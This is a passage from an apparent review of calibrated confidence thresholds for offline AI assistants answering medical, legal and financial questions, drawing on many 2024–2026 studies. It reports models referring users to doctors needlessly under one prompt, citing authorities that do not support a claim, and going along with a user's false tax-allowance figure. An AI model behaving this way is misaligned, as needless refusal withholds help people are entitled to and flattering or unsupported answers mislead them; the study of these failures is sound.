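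The training still made MedGemma safer on those questions. It answers 23% of them correctly with an ECE of 0.18, so its average confidence is at most about 0.42, and an app with a sensible threshold would decline most of them. But the app could not identify which questions the model answers correctly.

Developers can get much of the improvement in calibration without training the model. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested image models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and found every one overconfident. Qwen3-VL was right 56% of the time with an average confidence of 86% at 2 billion parameters, and right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95% at 32 billion. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, adjusting stated confidence with a fitted logistic curve cut its expected calibration error on open questions from 0.42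 to 0.04.

The curve doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so Byun and colleagues also added a signal that measures how well the image supports the answer. This raised AUROC by 5 points on average, and by 10 for stated confidence on open questions. Much of the improvement in Senoglu and colleagues' ranking also came from comparing answers with and without the evidence. The same idea might work for text. An app could delete the child's weight from the question and run the model again. If the dose stayed the same, the model had probably not used the weight. Neither study tried this, and the second run would double the waiting time.

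### Checks before the threshold

*Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline assistant for pregnancy and newborn care that the organisation HelpMum built for use in Nigeria. The researchers sorted their test questions into four levels and set the required response for each level.

| Level | Situation | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Routine question without a warning sign | Answer it clearly |
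| E1 | Unclear, incomplete or conflicting information | Admit the limit, ask for the minimum that would help, and recommend care if appropriate |
| E2 | Possible warning sign, urgency uncertain | Put prompt assessment first and ask only what the decision requires |
| E3 | Emergency, such as severe bleeding, a seizure, loss of consciousness or severe difficulty breathing | Advise emergency care in person at once, without reassurance or long questioning |

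Okenla and colleagues use these levels to grade answers, and the app does not compute them as it runs. A developer could build them into the app as follows:

1. Before the model answers a question about someone who is ill, the app shows a short list of danger signs and asks whether any apply. Clinicians write the list, and ordinary code acts on it. A single "yes" brings up the emergency instructions, however confident the model is. The model can also look for danger in the user's message and raise an alarm, but it cannot cancel one.
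2. The app asks for the facts that the answer depends on, usually age, weight, pregnancy, other medicines and how long the problem has lasted. It leaves out those that cannot matter.
3. The model answers, and the app compares its calibrated confidence with the threshold for this user and this kind of question.
4. If the person needs care, the app tells them how soon, where to go and what to say there.

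Showing users a list of warning signs is safer than searching their messages for alarming words, because a parent may write "she's gone all floppy", which a word list may not include. The on-screen list still depends on the user recognising the sign, and some people will tap "none" just to reach the answer, so the model should also be able to raise an alarm.

The questions in the second step should also be set in advance. MedGemma was among the best interviewers in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, but in ten rounds of conversation it drew out only 56% of the facts about patients' medical history and medicines. A standard form would always include a question about other medicines, even when the model would have left it out.

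More facts do not always improve the answer. When Dolphin and Knowles added details such as age, symptoms and duration to the photographs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed more with the dermatologists on all four measures and Gemini 3 Flash agreed less on all four. This comparison included only 78 cases, so some of the changes may be due to chance. A developer should still check that the model uses each fact properly before asking users for it.

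For the fourth step, Okenla and colleagues forbid the assistant to invent telephone numbers or claim that a service is available. Addresses should therefore come from a directory that the developer includes in the app and labels with a date, so that the user can see how old it is.

### The child's dose, step by step

The parent of the feverish four-year-old first sees the list of danger signs, and none apply. The app then asks for the child's weight, the strength printed on the bottle, any other medicine since yesterday, the time of the last dose and how long the fever has lasted, but does not ask about pregnancy.

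With these facts, the dose is a matter of arithmetic:

millilitres = weight × milligrams per kilogram / milligrams per millilitre

Suppose the app contains a table, checked by a pharmacist, that gives 15 milligrams per kilogram for this medicine (the numbers only illustrate the calculation). The child weighs 16 kilograms and the liquid contains 24 milligrams per millilitre, so the dose is 16 × 15 / 24 = 10 millilitres. For a stronger version with 50 milligrams per millilitre, the dose would be 4.8 millilitres. A parent who gave 10 millilitres of the stronger version would give just over twice the intended amount.

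The app should do this sum in code and leave the model to explain it. Then, even if the model regularly confuses the two strengths, the confusion can't affect the dose as long as the parent reads the label correctly and confirms the figures on the screen. If the medicine is not in the table, the model has to supply the dose from memory, and its answer has to pass that parent's threshold. In both cases the app should first point the parent to the dosing instructions on the bottle, since they are a better source than a small model's memory.

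If the weight is missing, the app asks for it once more and suggests a way to find out, such as standing on the bathroom scales with and without the child. If the parent still only knows that the child weighs between 13 and 20 kilograms, a dose based on the lower weight is 8.1 millilitres. That is 35% too little for a 20-kilogram child, but it is not too much for any child in the range. A dose based on the middle of the range would be 27% too much for a 13-kilogram child. Since a low dose usually does less harm than a high one, the app can show the smaller amount to a parent who can't get help and explain why it is low. If the parent is near a pharmacy, the app should send them to the pharmacist.

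A missing strength is more serious. A bottle with an unreadable label may not hold the medicine the parent thinks it does, so the app should not give a dose.

The answer about the dose also does not settle whether the child should see a doctor. If the fever has lasted for several days, the app may need to both show the correct dose and refer the parent. A gate that chooses between answering and referring would omit the referral whenever confidence in the dose was high. For the parent near a pharmacy whose child's weight is unknown, a complete referral might read: "Ask a pharmacist today. Take the bottle with you, and tell them when the last dose was. Call an ambulance if your child becomes hard to wake or struggles to breathe."

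### Referring too often

A model's prompt, as well as low confidence, can lead it to send people to a doctor needlessly. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs Gemma 4 E4B at four bits. With the original prompt, the model told the user to see a doctor on about a third of the questions. Ren rewrote the prompt to address the user as a clinician, require concrete first steps before any referral, and allow standard medicines and doses with a reminder to check them. Needless referrals fell to about 3%, and the amount of correct guidance in the answers roughly doubled.

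Unsafe answers hardly increased, according to a language model that graded them. On an earlier set of answers, that grader had agreed with doctors on 84% of the criteria they considered met but only 68% of those they considered unmet, so it may have missed some failures. The new prompt would also be unsuitable for parents. A trained nurse can check a dose, and is often the person an app for parents would refer them to.

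Over-triage is common even among professionals. In the study of five million visits, they over-triaged 28.9%, nearly nine times as many as they under-triaged. Nurses accept this because a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary examination. But an over-triaged user at home has to make a journey, and how much of a burden that is depends on where they live.

Suppose an app receives 1,000 medical questions, of which 10 involve an emergency. A short list of danger signs catches 9 of them and sends 50 other people to hospital needlessly. A longer list catches all 10 but sends 300 others needlessly, so catching the last emergency takes 250 extra trips. That may be worthwhile where people live near a hospital, but it may not be where each trip takes a day and costs a week's wages. People who have made one needless trip may also ignore the next warning.

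The app can avoid much of this conflict by sending the user to emergency care at once only for signs on the short list. For the extra signs on the long list, it asks one or two further questions, as Okenla and colleagues require for their level E2. A rash might be one of these extra signs, for instance, and the app would then ask whether the child is drowsy.

Distance from a clinic should not change the advice in an emergency. A child who is struggling to breathe needs a hospital even if it is six hours away, and the app should also explain what to do on the way. For less urgent problems, a user without a clinic nearby needs more than a referral. Ren's order, with first steps before the referral, suits this case. The app can give the safe first step and tell the user to make the trip only if specific warning signs appear or the person hasn't improved by a set time.

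### Offline assistants for health workers

HelpMum's assistant and MAM-AI come closest to real use, but neither has evidence from patients. Ren describes MAM-AI as a research prototype, and its planned field test in Zanzibar did not take place. Okenla and colleagues tested HelpMum's assistant on a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory, where it answered offline in a median of 14.3 seconds. This shows that it can run on an affordable phone, but does not show whether mothers or health workers understand the answers and act on them.

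The quality of HelpMum's answers is encouraging. Okenla and colleagues compared Gemma 4 E2B with the much smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B in 45 conversations. Qwen was faster and used less memory, but they chose Gemma because Qwen lost track of earlier facts more often. Clinicians then rated 150 of Gemma's answers at 3.80 out of 4 on average and accepted 147 of them. But HelpMum's own doctors wrote the questions, which were probably clearer and more complete than a worried user's. Only 20 of the questions described an emergency. Even if all 20 answers were acceptable, the true failure rate in emergencies could be as high as 14%, by the same kind of upper bound a developer would use to set a threshold.

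Both assistants can look up passages from medical guidance stored on the phone to make up for what a small model does not know, but the benefit was small. Okenla and colleagues compared answers to 74 questions with and without the passages. With them, 11 answers improved, 52 stayed about the same and 11 got worse, 4 of those because of the passage itself. Ren likewise found that the passages did not improve Gemma's answers on average, even though the search usually found the right ones. The assistants therefore still need the danger signs and the threshold.

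Ren also had to choose between two models of the same size. One gave more helpful answers but sometimes made dangerous errors, so Ren chose the other, which kept closer to the guidelines, and used the new prompt to make it more helpful. The app works only in English, because Ren withdrew an earlier English and Swahili version whose safety prompt nobody had tested in Swahili. This caution leaves out nurses who would rather ask in Swahili, and a field trial in Zanzibar would need a tested Swahili version to include them.

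## Legal and financial questions

A tenant's deadline can vary by jurisdiction and change over time, whereas the dose of a children's medicine depends on the child's weight and the strength of the liquid in much the same way everywhere. A model can therefore state a real rule with high confidence and still mislead the tenant, because the rule applies elsewhere or is out of date. Financial questions add another difficulty, because an answer can be correct in every detail and still be bad advice for the person who asked.

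### Authority that does not exist or does not apply

In law, an authority is a source cited to support a legal claim, such as a statute or an earlier judgment. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that an answer is reliable only if its authority exists, supports the claim, applies to the place and the facts, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it. In their example, somebody who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real rule gives 30 days, but the next paragraph of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A check that the cited rule exists and concerns appeals would pass the wrong answer of 30 days. That error would only make the user hurry, but telling someone who has 30 days that they have 60 could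 lose them the appeal.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

A model's high confidence in an answer is also little evidence that the citation next to it is right. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) gave 238 questions from Taiwan's bar exams to four models, all hosted or too large for a phone, and asked them to reason step by step. The models usually included citations without being asked. In criminal law, 24% to 42% of the responses had the right answer but did not cite the governing provision, and 15% to 22% cited it but had the wrong answer.

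Liao then added a sentence to the prompt allowing the model to omit any article number it was unsure of. In civil law, the share of responses that cited articles fell from between 71% and 90% to about 5% for three of the models, while their accuracy changed by less than one point. The fourth model's share fell from 96% to 57%. The sentence adds almost nothing to the prompt's length, so an offline app should include it. The app can also check each remaining citation against a stored list of provisions and remove any that aren't on it.

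Storing the text of the law on the phone helps only if the app finds every provision that the question depends on. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety rules. Each question needed two linked provisions, such as one that sets a limit as a share of a building's floor area and another that defines floor area. Given both provisions, Qwen3-8B answered 79.5% of the questions correctly. When the researchers withheld the second provision and told the model to say if it could not determine the answer, it said so on only 51.3% of the questions.

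That figure may make the model look slightly worse than it is. Qwen3-8B still got 56% right without any legal text, so it probably answered some questions correctly from memory when it should have abstained. Further training on legal text made the model more accurate when it had complete information, but less likely to abstain when a provision was missing. Developers should therefore not assume that legal training makes a model safer, and should have the app retrieve linked provisions together.

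### When the right answer is missing

Demir tested what happens when a list of possible authorities does not contain the right one. The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. For each excerpt, the model must choose the earlier case's holding (what the court decided on the point at issue) from a list of five. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 questions, and in 1,670 of them replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" was correct.

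Six of the ten hosted models generate text. The other four are decision models, a type that appeared in September 2026 and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. In the table, a wrong pick means choosing a holding when none of those listed was right, and a false abstention means choosing "none" when the right holding was listed.

| Model | Type | Right, original test | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
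|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Text | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
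| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Accuracy on the original test is a poor guide to what a model does when the right holding is missing. Jev and GPT-6 Luna were about equally accurate on the original test, but GPT-6 Luna made more than twice as many wrong picks when the right holding was missing.

Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, which can run on a local computer, on 10,000 further questions. One version learned to reproduce Jev's probabilities without seeing the correct answers, and another learned from the correct answers. The last column of the next table gives the selective risk (the share of chosen holdings that were wrong), calculated from Demir's figures.

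| Qwen3-8B | ECE | Wrong picks | False abstentions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.504 | 21.8% | 58.1% | 47% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 0.025 | 31.2% | 24.6% | 31% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.023 | 38.1% | 7.2% | 27% |

The untrained model made the fewest wrong picks in either table, but it chose "none" on most questions whether or not that was correct (78% of the questions where it was and 58% of those where it was not). After training on Jev's probabilities, these figures were 69% and 25%. The trained model was better at distinguishing questions where the right holding was missing from those where it was listed, and the holdings it chose were more often right. But because it chose a holding far more often, it also gave more wrong ones in total, about 19 per 100 questions instead of 17.

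Better calibration did not make the model more cautious. A calibrated model that gives one holding a probability of 0.4 and every other option less will still choose that holding, and will be wrong in 60% of such cases. To make the system cautious, an app has to set a minimum probability for showing an answer. An app that requires 0.9 would withhold this one, but the threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, which they were not before training.

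Demir does not report how many of the trained model's answers would pass such a threshold, but a related result suggests few would. When Demir paired a decision model with a text-generating one and counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less.

Each version of Qwen3-8B was also trained only once, and a developer would have to recalibrate it after quantization. Demir acknowledges that the test covers only one kind of missing legal authority. In practice, the authority may come from the wrong jurisdiction or no longer be in force, and the tenant does not supply a list of options.

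### The wrong country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts, in English and in Chinese, about matters such as unemployment insurance. The prompts did not name a country. Three of the models were small (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts described US rules, and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts described China's.

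When not asked for a single answer, the models more often compared several countries or stayed general. Those developed in the United States gave US rules in 29% of their responses to English prompts, and those developed in China did so in 16%. An app can easily demand a single answer by accident when it asks for only a figure or a deadline so that it can score the model's confidence. The app therefore has to establish the jurisdiction first and put it in the prompt.

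Asking the model again would probably not reveal that it had assumed the wrong country, because the same language would lead to the same assumption. Language is also an unreliable sign of where a person lives. A Chinese-speaking tenant in Manchester needs English law, and so does someone elsewhere asking about their flat there. A phone can often determine its location offline, but that location doesn't show which home the question is about.

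Knowing the user's country may not be enough to tell which law applies. The British consumer organisation Which? found that AI tools often overlooked differences in the law between regions of the United Kingdom. The app should therefore ask, "Where is the home?", offer England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as separate choices, and repeat the place in its answer. If the developer has not prepared the app for that place, it should give only general information and a referral.

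### Knowledge that has expired

An offline model has no information about changes made after its training, and its confidence does not fall when a rule changes. In England, the ban on "no fault" evictions took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Zoopla's *Renters' Rights Act comes into law*. Loc (2026) explains in *Landlords face new eviction process as Section 21 abolished* that landlords can no longer use the Section 21 procedure and must rely on Section 8 of the Housing Act 1988. The training data of a model trained in 2025 may include a lot of text about the reform, but that text would describe it as a future change.

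*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 questions about German laws that changed after the models were trained. One question is about a tenant who emails an objection to a landlord's notice. Before 1 January 2025 the law required a signed letter, but now an email is enough. A model trained on the old rule would wrongly tell the tenant that the objection was invalid.

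Without access to the current law, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have done about as well or better. The prompt gave the models a set sentence for declining to answer, which Claude used 22 times and GPT-5.1 never used. When a program gave the models only provisions in force on the date in the question, both reached the right conclusion on 83% to 87% of the questions. Even with these provisions, the reasoning was fully correct in only about half of the answers. The study did not include small models.

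Models also make the opposite mistake. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) reports that they tend to choose the newer version of a law even when the older one governs the case. Simple hints about how laws apply over time helped substantially. The app therefore needs both today's date and the date of the tenant's notice, because an older notice may fall under the earlier rules.

Tax limits change on a schedule. On 12 November 2026, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) raised the amount that workers can pay into a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, from $24,500 in 2026 to $25,500 in 2027. Percival (2026) explains in *401(k) contribution limit rises for 2027* that most savers aged 50 or over can pay in up to $34,000, and that a new matching payment replaces a tax credit for some people on lower incomes. The limit for individual retirement accounts stays at $7,500, according to Stimson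 (2026) in *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027*. A model that repeats the 2026 limits for 2027 would therefore be wrong about 401(k)s but right about individual retirement accounts, and its confidence would not distinguish the wrong figure from the right one.

Fitting a new calibration curve before release does not solve this, because the labels describe the law on that day. The developer can at least reduce the confidence as time passes:

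chance of being right now = calibrated confidence × chance that the rule has not changed

If a tenth of the rules in a field change each year, a confidence of 0.95 in an answer falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after one year and 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.77 after two. At a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would stop giving that answer within the first year. The yearly rate is an estimate, and a fixed expiry date is better for limits that governments review every year.

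### Tying answers to a date and a source

The following rules take the figures most likely to expire out of the model's hands.

1. The developer keeps tax limits, rates, legal deadlines and the contact details of advisers in a table. Each entry has a place, a first and last day of validity, an official source and the day on which somebody last checked it. The model may explain a figure from the table but may not supply one from memory.

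2. The app asks which date matters. For the tenant it may be the day the landlord delivered the notice, and for a saver it is the tax year of the payment.

3. Ordinary code compares that date with the table. A simple test, which *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses for documents, is whether something replaced the entry on or before the date in question. The same paper cites evidence that outdated documents can overturn answers a model had right, and that stating when old evidence stops applying helps larger models. A small model may not benefit, so the code should remove expired entries before the model sees them.

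4. Every entry gets a last day, even if no change is due. Parliaments can amend housing law at any time, so the developer might set a review date six months ahead. After that, the app names the official source and withholds the figure.

5. The screen shows the period and the source with the figure, for example "$24,500 for 2026. Source: IRS, checked on 1 October 2026."

6. If the table ends before the period in question, the app says so. It may still show the last figure, clearly labelled, when an outdated number would be harmless. A worker who keeps to the 2026 limit in 2027 stays within the new one. The app could not have known that in October, because limits can also fall, so it should tell the worker to check before paying in the full amount.

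These rules need a developer to maintain the table, which limits how many places an app can cover. But the table is small, so an app that connects occasionally can download all of it without revealing what the user has asked. A user willing to go online can also consult an official service, such as the UK government's chatbot, which draws on more than 80,000 government web pages.

### Tests of money and tax advice

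Even chatbots with access to the web give outdated answers. In 2026 Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools and marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy. Google's Gemini scored 67%, Microsoft's Copilot 66%, Google's AI Overviews 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not the share that were correct. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, which is a fair objection if the scores are used to rank the tools.

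Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred a user with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, so even a cautious referral can be out of date. Several tools gave American information about travel insurance and investing when the question did not mention the United Kingdom.

In an earlier test, Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance for ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts, was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure and gave advice that could have led the user to break the rules. A confidence score for the investment advice would not reveal this mistake, because it was in the question. An app can check any limit the user mentions against a dated table of official limits before the model answers.

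Calculation was a further weakness in 2025. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of the time on 51 US tax returns. The models misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. Current models are much stronger, but the recommendation to leave the calculation to ordinary tax software still suits a phone, because such software takes little memory and gives the same result every time.

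There is little evidence on small models. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) tested 27 models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 20 financial datasets. The tasks included judging the tone of a text and predicting bankruptcies, but not advising a person. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) comes closer to testing advice. Its 8-billion-parameter model answered 504 questions from online money forums. The answers were well structured and addressed the sums and dates that users had mentioned. Their main weakness was invented or outdated details, such as nonexistent grant programmes and old tax brackets. A reader without other information would have trouble spotting these errors, because the rest of the answer fits their situation so well.

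### Correct advice that does not suit the person

Financial regulators in many countries require advice to be suitable, meaning it must fit the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. "Shares have usually earned more than savings accounts over long periods" is true, but it is a poor reason to invest next year's rent in shares. No confidence signal described so far would detect this mismatch, because each one estimates only whether a statement is correct.

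*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's advice depends on one answer about risk. It used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take, with four possible replies, and 41% chose a different reply the second time. The researchers described 800 of the households to seven hosted models twice, changing only that reply, and asked what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks.

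Across all 800 households, the recommended share changed by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Among households whose reply changed, the average was 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt changed the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. An app that measures confidence by agreement among repeated answers would therefore report high confidence in advice that could be overturned if the household replied differently on another day. The average change was largest for people under 40, at 20 points, compared with 10 for those aged 60 or over.

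Some movement is right, because a person's attitude should affect the advice. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much by treating each reply as a true attitude plus noise:

estimated attitude = attitude predicted from the facts + λ × (reply − attitude predicted from the facts)

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two replies (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in replies that facts such as age and wealth explain (0.21). This gives λ = 0.26/0.79 = 0.33, so a change of one level in the reply should move the estimated attitude by only a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much. This excess is less certain than the movement itself, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys and some people's attitudes did change. If the replies are more reliable than the correlation suggests, the excess is smaller.

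Warning the models that the reply was unreliable had a bad side effect. People who had said they would take no financial risk were told to put an average of 22% in stocks, up from 4%. Asking the client about the reply worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the adviser asked when the latest reply differed from the earlier one by one level. If the client said the new reply was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points, compared with 33.5 when the adviser did not ask. If the client confirmed the change, the advice still changed to match.

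The clients' replies in that test were unambiguous, and none of the models was small. But an offline app can do the same check in code. It can store earlier replies on the phone, where no company sees them, and ask the user about any new reply that conflicts with them.

A developer also cannot calibrate recommendations the way they can calibrate answers about doses or deadlines, because nobody can mark a recommendation right or wrong. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim to know the right share of stocks for any household. The threshold therefore suits the facts in a financial answer, such as a limit or a penalty. For the choice itself, the assistant should explain what each option would lead to and leave the recommendation to an adviser who can ask further questions.

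### The tenant's notice

The tenant asks whether the date on an eviction notice is final. As with a medical question, the app checks for urgency before confidence. It asks whether anyone has changed the locks, and whether the tenant has a date for a court hearing or for officers to carry out the eviction. It then asks where the home is, what the paper's heading is, who sent it, when it arrived, which dates it contains, and whether the tenant rents the whole home or a room in the landlord's home. The answers determine how quickly the tenant needs help. Housing lawyers in each place should check the intervals below, which are only a starting point.

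| What the tenant reports | What the assistant may say | When to get help |
|---|---|---|
| Changed locks, or officers due to come | Whom to call and which papers to have ready | At once |
| Papers from a court, or a paper the tenant cannot identify | Follow the earliest date on the paper, and do not miss a hearing | The same day |
| A landlord's notice with a date that has passed or is less than two weeks away | The date may not be the day they have to leave, but they should act as if it matters | The same day, or the next morning if advice lines are closed |
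| A landlord's notice with a later date | The general procedure, if the table covers that place and is current | Within three working days |

If the home is in England and the tenant has a Section 21 notice with a date in November 2026, the assistant can say that landlords can no longer use this procedure and now need a reason from an official list, provided the assistant's entry is current. It should not tell the tenant to ignore the notice, because the landlord may send a valid one next, and the tenant may have misread the heading. If it is a Section 8 notice, an adviser should assess the landlord's reason, since some of the listed reasons are mandatory and others leave the court a choice.

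Legal answers can also depend on small details. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes questions such as whether a landlord may serve eviction papers by ordinary mail and whether a notice must explain how the tenant can fix the problem. A developer can test the assistant with questions like these, but should not let a small model declare a notice invalid from memory.

The model should not calculate a legal deadline without a current entry, however high its confidence. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a similar rule for grading legal answers, in which a high-risk response gets no credit for its handling of the question if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law. They also object to blanket refusals because these withhold information that the user could safely have. A useful reply to a tenant whose notice runs out next week might be: "This date may not be the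 day you have to leave. Do not move out or hand back the keys before a housing adviser has read the notice. Photograph every page tonight, and call an adviser tomorrow morning."

### The early pension

The 56-year-old worker who wants to draw a pension early usually has more time than the tenant. The app asks for the country, then whether the pension is a promised income for life or a pot of savings, because the two need different calculations. For a promised income, it asks what the scheme would pay now and at the normal pension age. It also asks why the worker needs the money, for how long, and whether anyone else depends on this income.

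Suppose the scheme would pay 12,000 a year from age 65, or 7,800 a year from now on (the numbers only illustrate the calculation). The app can do this sum in code:

received before 65 = 9 × 7,800 = 70,200

lost each year after 65 = 12,000 − 7,800 = 4,200

years until the loss exceeds the gain = 70,200 / 4,200 = 16.7

On the figures given, before tax and ignoring interest and later increases, drawing the pension early gives the worker more money in total only if they die before about 82. This does not settle what the worker should do. Somebody with a serious illness may be right to take the money now. A healthy worker with no other savings may be unable to live on 7,800 a year at 80, even though they would have received more in total by then. A worker who only needs to clear a debt might do better to arrange smaller repayments instead of drawing the pension early.

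The assistant may explain the sum, say which steps the worker cannot undo, and list what to ask the scheme, including how much tax is due and whether the figures are guaranteed. It takes the minimum age and the tax rules from the dated table or refers the worker to the official source. It should not write "you should take it", even if the worker asks for a yes or no.

The worker should speak to the scheme and an independent adviser before signing anything. Waiting a few weeks for an appointment usually does little harm, so d is close to 0 in the threshold formula and the assistant can be strict about the facts it states. Two replies call for faster action. If the worker cannot pay this month's rent or bills, the app refers them to a debt adviser the same day, because a pension may take weeks to pay out. If a caller is pressing the worker to move the pension quickly, the app tells the worker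 to stop, send no money or documents, and contact the scheme on a number from its own letters.

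## How people respond to advice, doubt and refusal

The threshold formula assumes that people act on the answers they get, but some users ignore right answers, others follow wrong ones, and many read a hedged sentence as a confident one. Poor wording can therefore cancel the benefit of a well-chosen threshold.

Many people already ask chatbots for advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey in which 45% of participants thought they would probably ask a language model for legal advice in future, with 25% saying so for civil disputes and 58% for tenancy law.

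Nearly all the research on how users respond used hosted models or answers that researchers prepared in advance, and participants usually judged invented cases or quiz questions. A parent with a feverish child at midnight may behave differently, so these studies are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

### Following a wrong answer

Even doctors can abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer and its cited sources from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They marked whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

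The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases where only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right at first.

| Case | Physician saw support in a source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

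Giving weight to the sources made sense, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two thirds of the physicians who had been right gave up their answer.

These figures don't prove that a citation causes this, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. A physician who found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, although the instructions were to judge the answer and its sources separately. The two percentages in the bottom row also come from only 48 decisions.

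Lay people have less knowledge to check a wrong answer against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 members of the public medical answers from doctors and from a now-outdated model. Four physicians had graded the model's answers for accuracy. Participants could not tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow them, including by seeking care they didn't need. Participants were rating answers to other people's questions, so the study measured only what they expected to do.

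Legal advice from a model can also seem more convincing than a lawyer's. Schneiders and colleagues gave lay people in the UK answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Lawyers wrote half the answers and ChatGPT wrote the other half. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. When they didn't know who had written the answers, they gave ChatGPT's an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment found the same preference with a smaller gap.

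When a label named the author of each answer, people no longer preferred ChatGPT's answers to the lawyers'. ChatGPT's answers scored 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30. The label did not make people warier of ChatGPT, so a notice that advice comes from an AI may not reduce anyone's willingness to act on it.

Schneiders and colleagues did not test whether higher confidence went with better advice, so the preference isn't necessarily over-reliance. One of their examples is still concerning. A council had told a homeowner to build a timber fence instead of a metal one, and ChatGPT recommended complying. The lawyer explained that the general rules limit a fence's height but not its material or colour, with exceptions for places such as conservation areas. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT might have given up a metal fence they were entitled to build.

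### Losing a right answer

People can also fail to benefit from a model that can answer correctly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three hosted models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

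When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better than these users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing the level of care.

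Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never supplied more. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were right. Only 39% of the conditions in users' final answers were right, so users were poor at picking the right suggestion.

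Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One model reply recommended lying down in a dark room, and the other correctly recommended emergency care.

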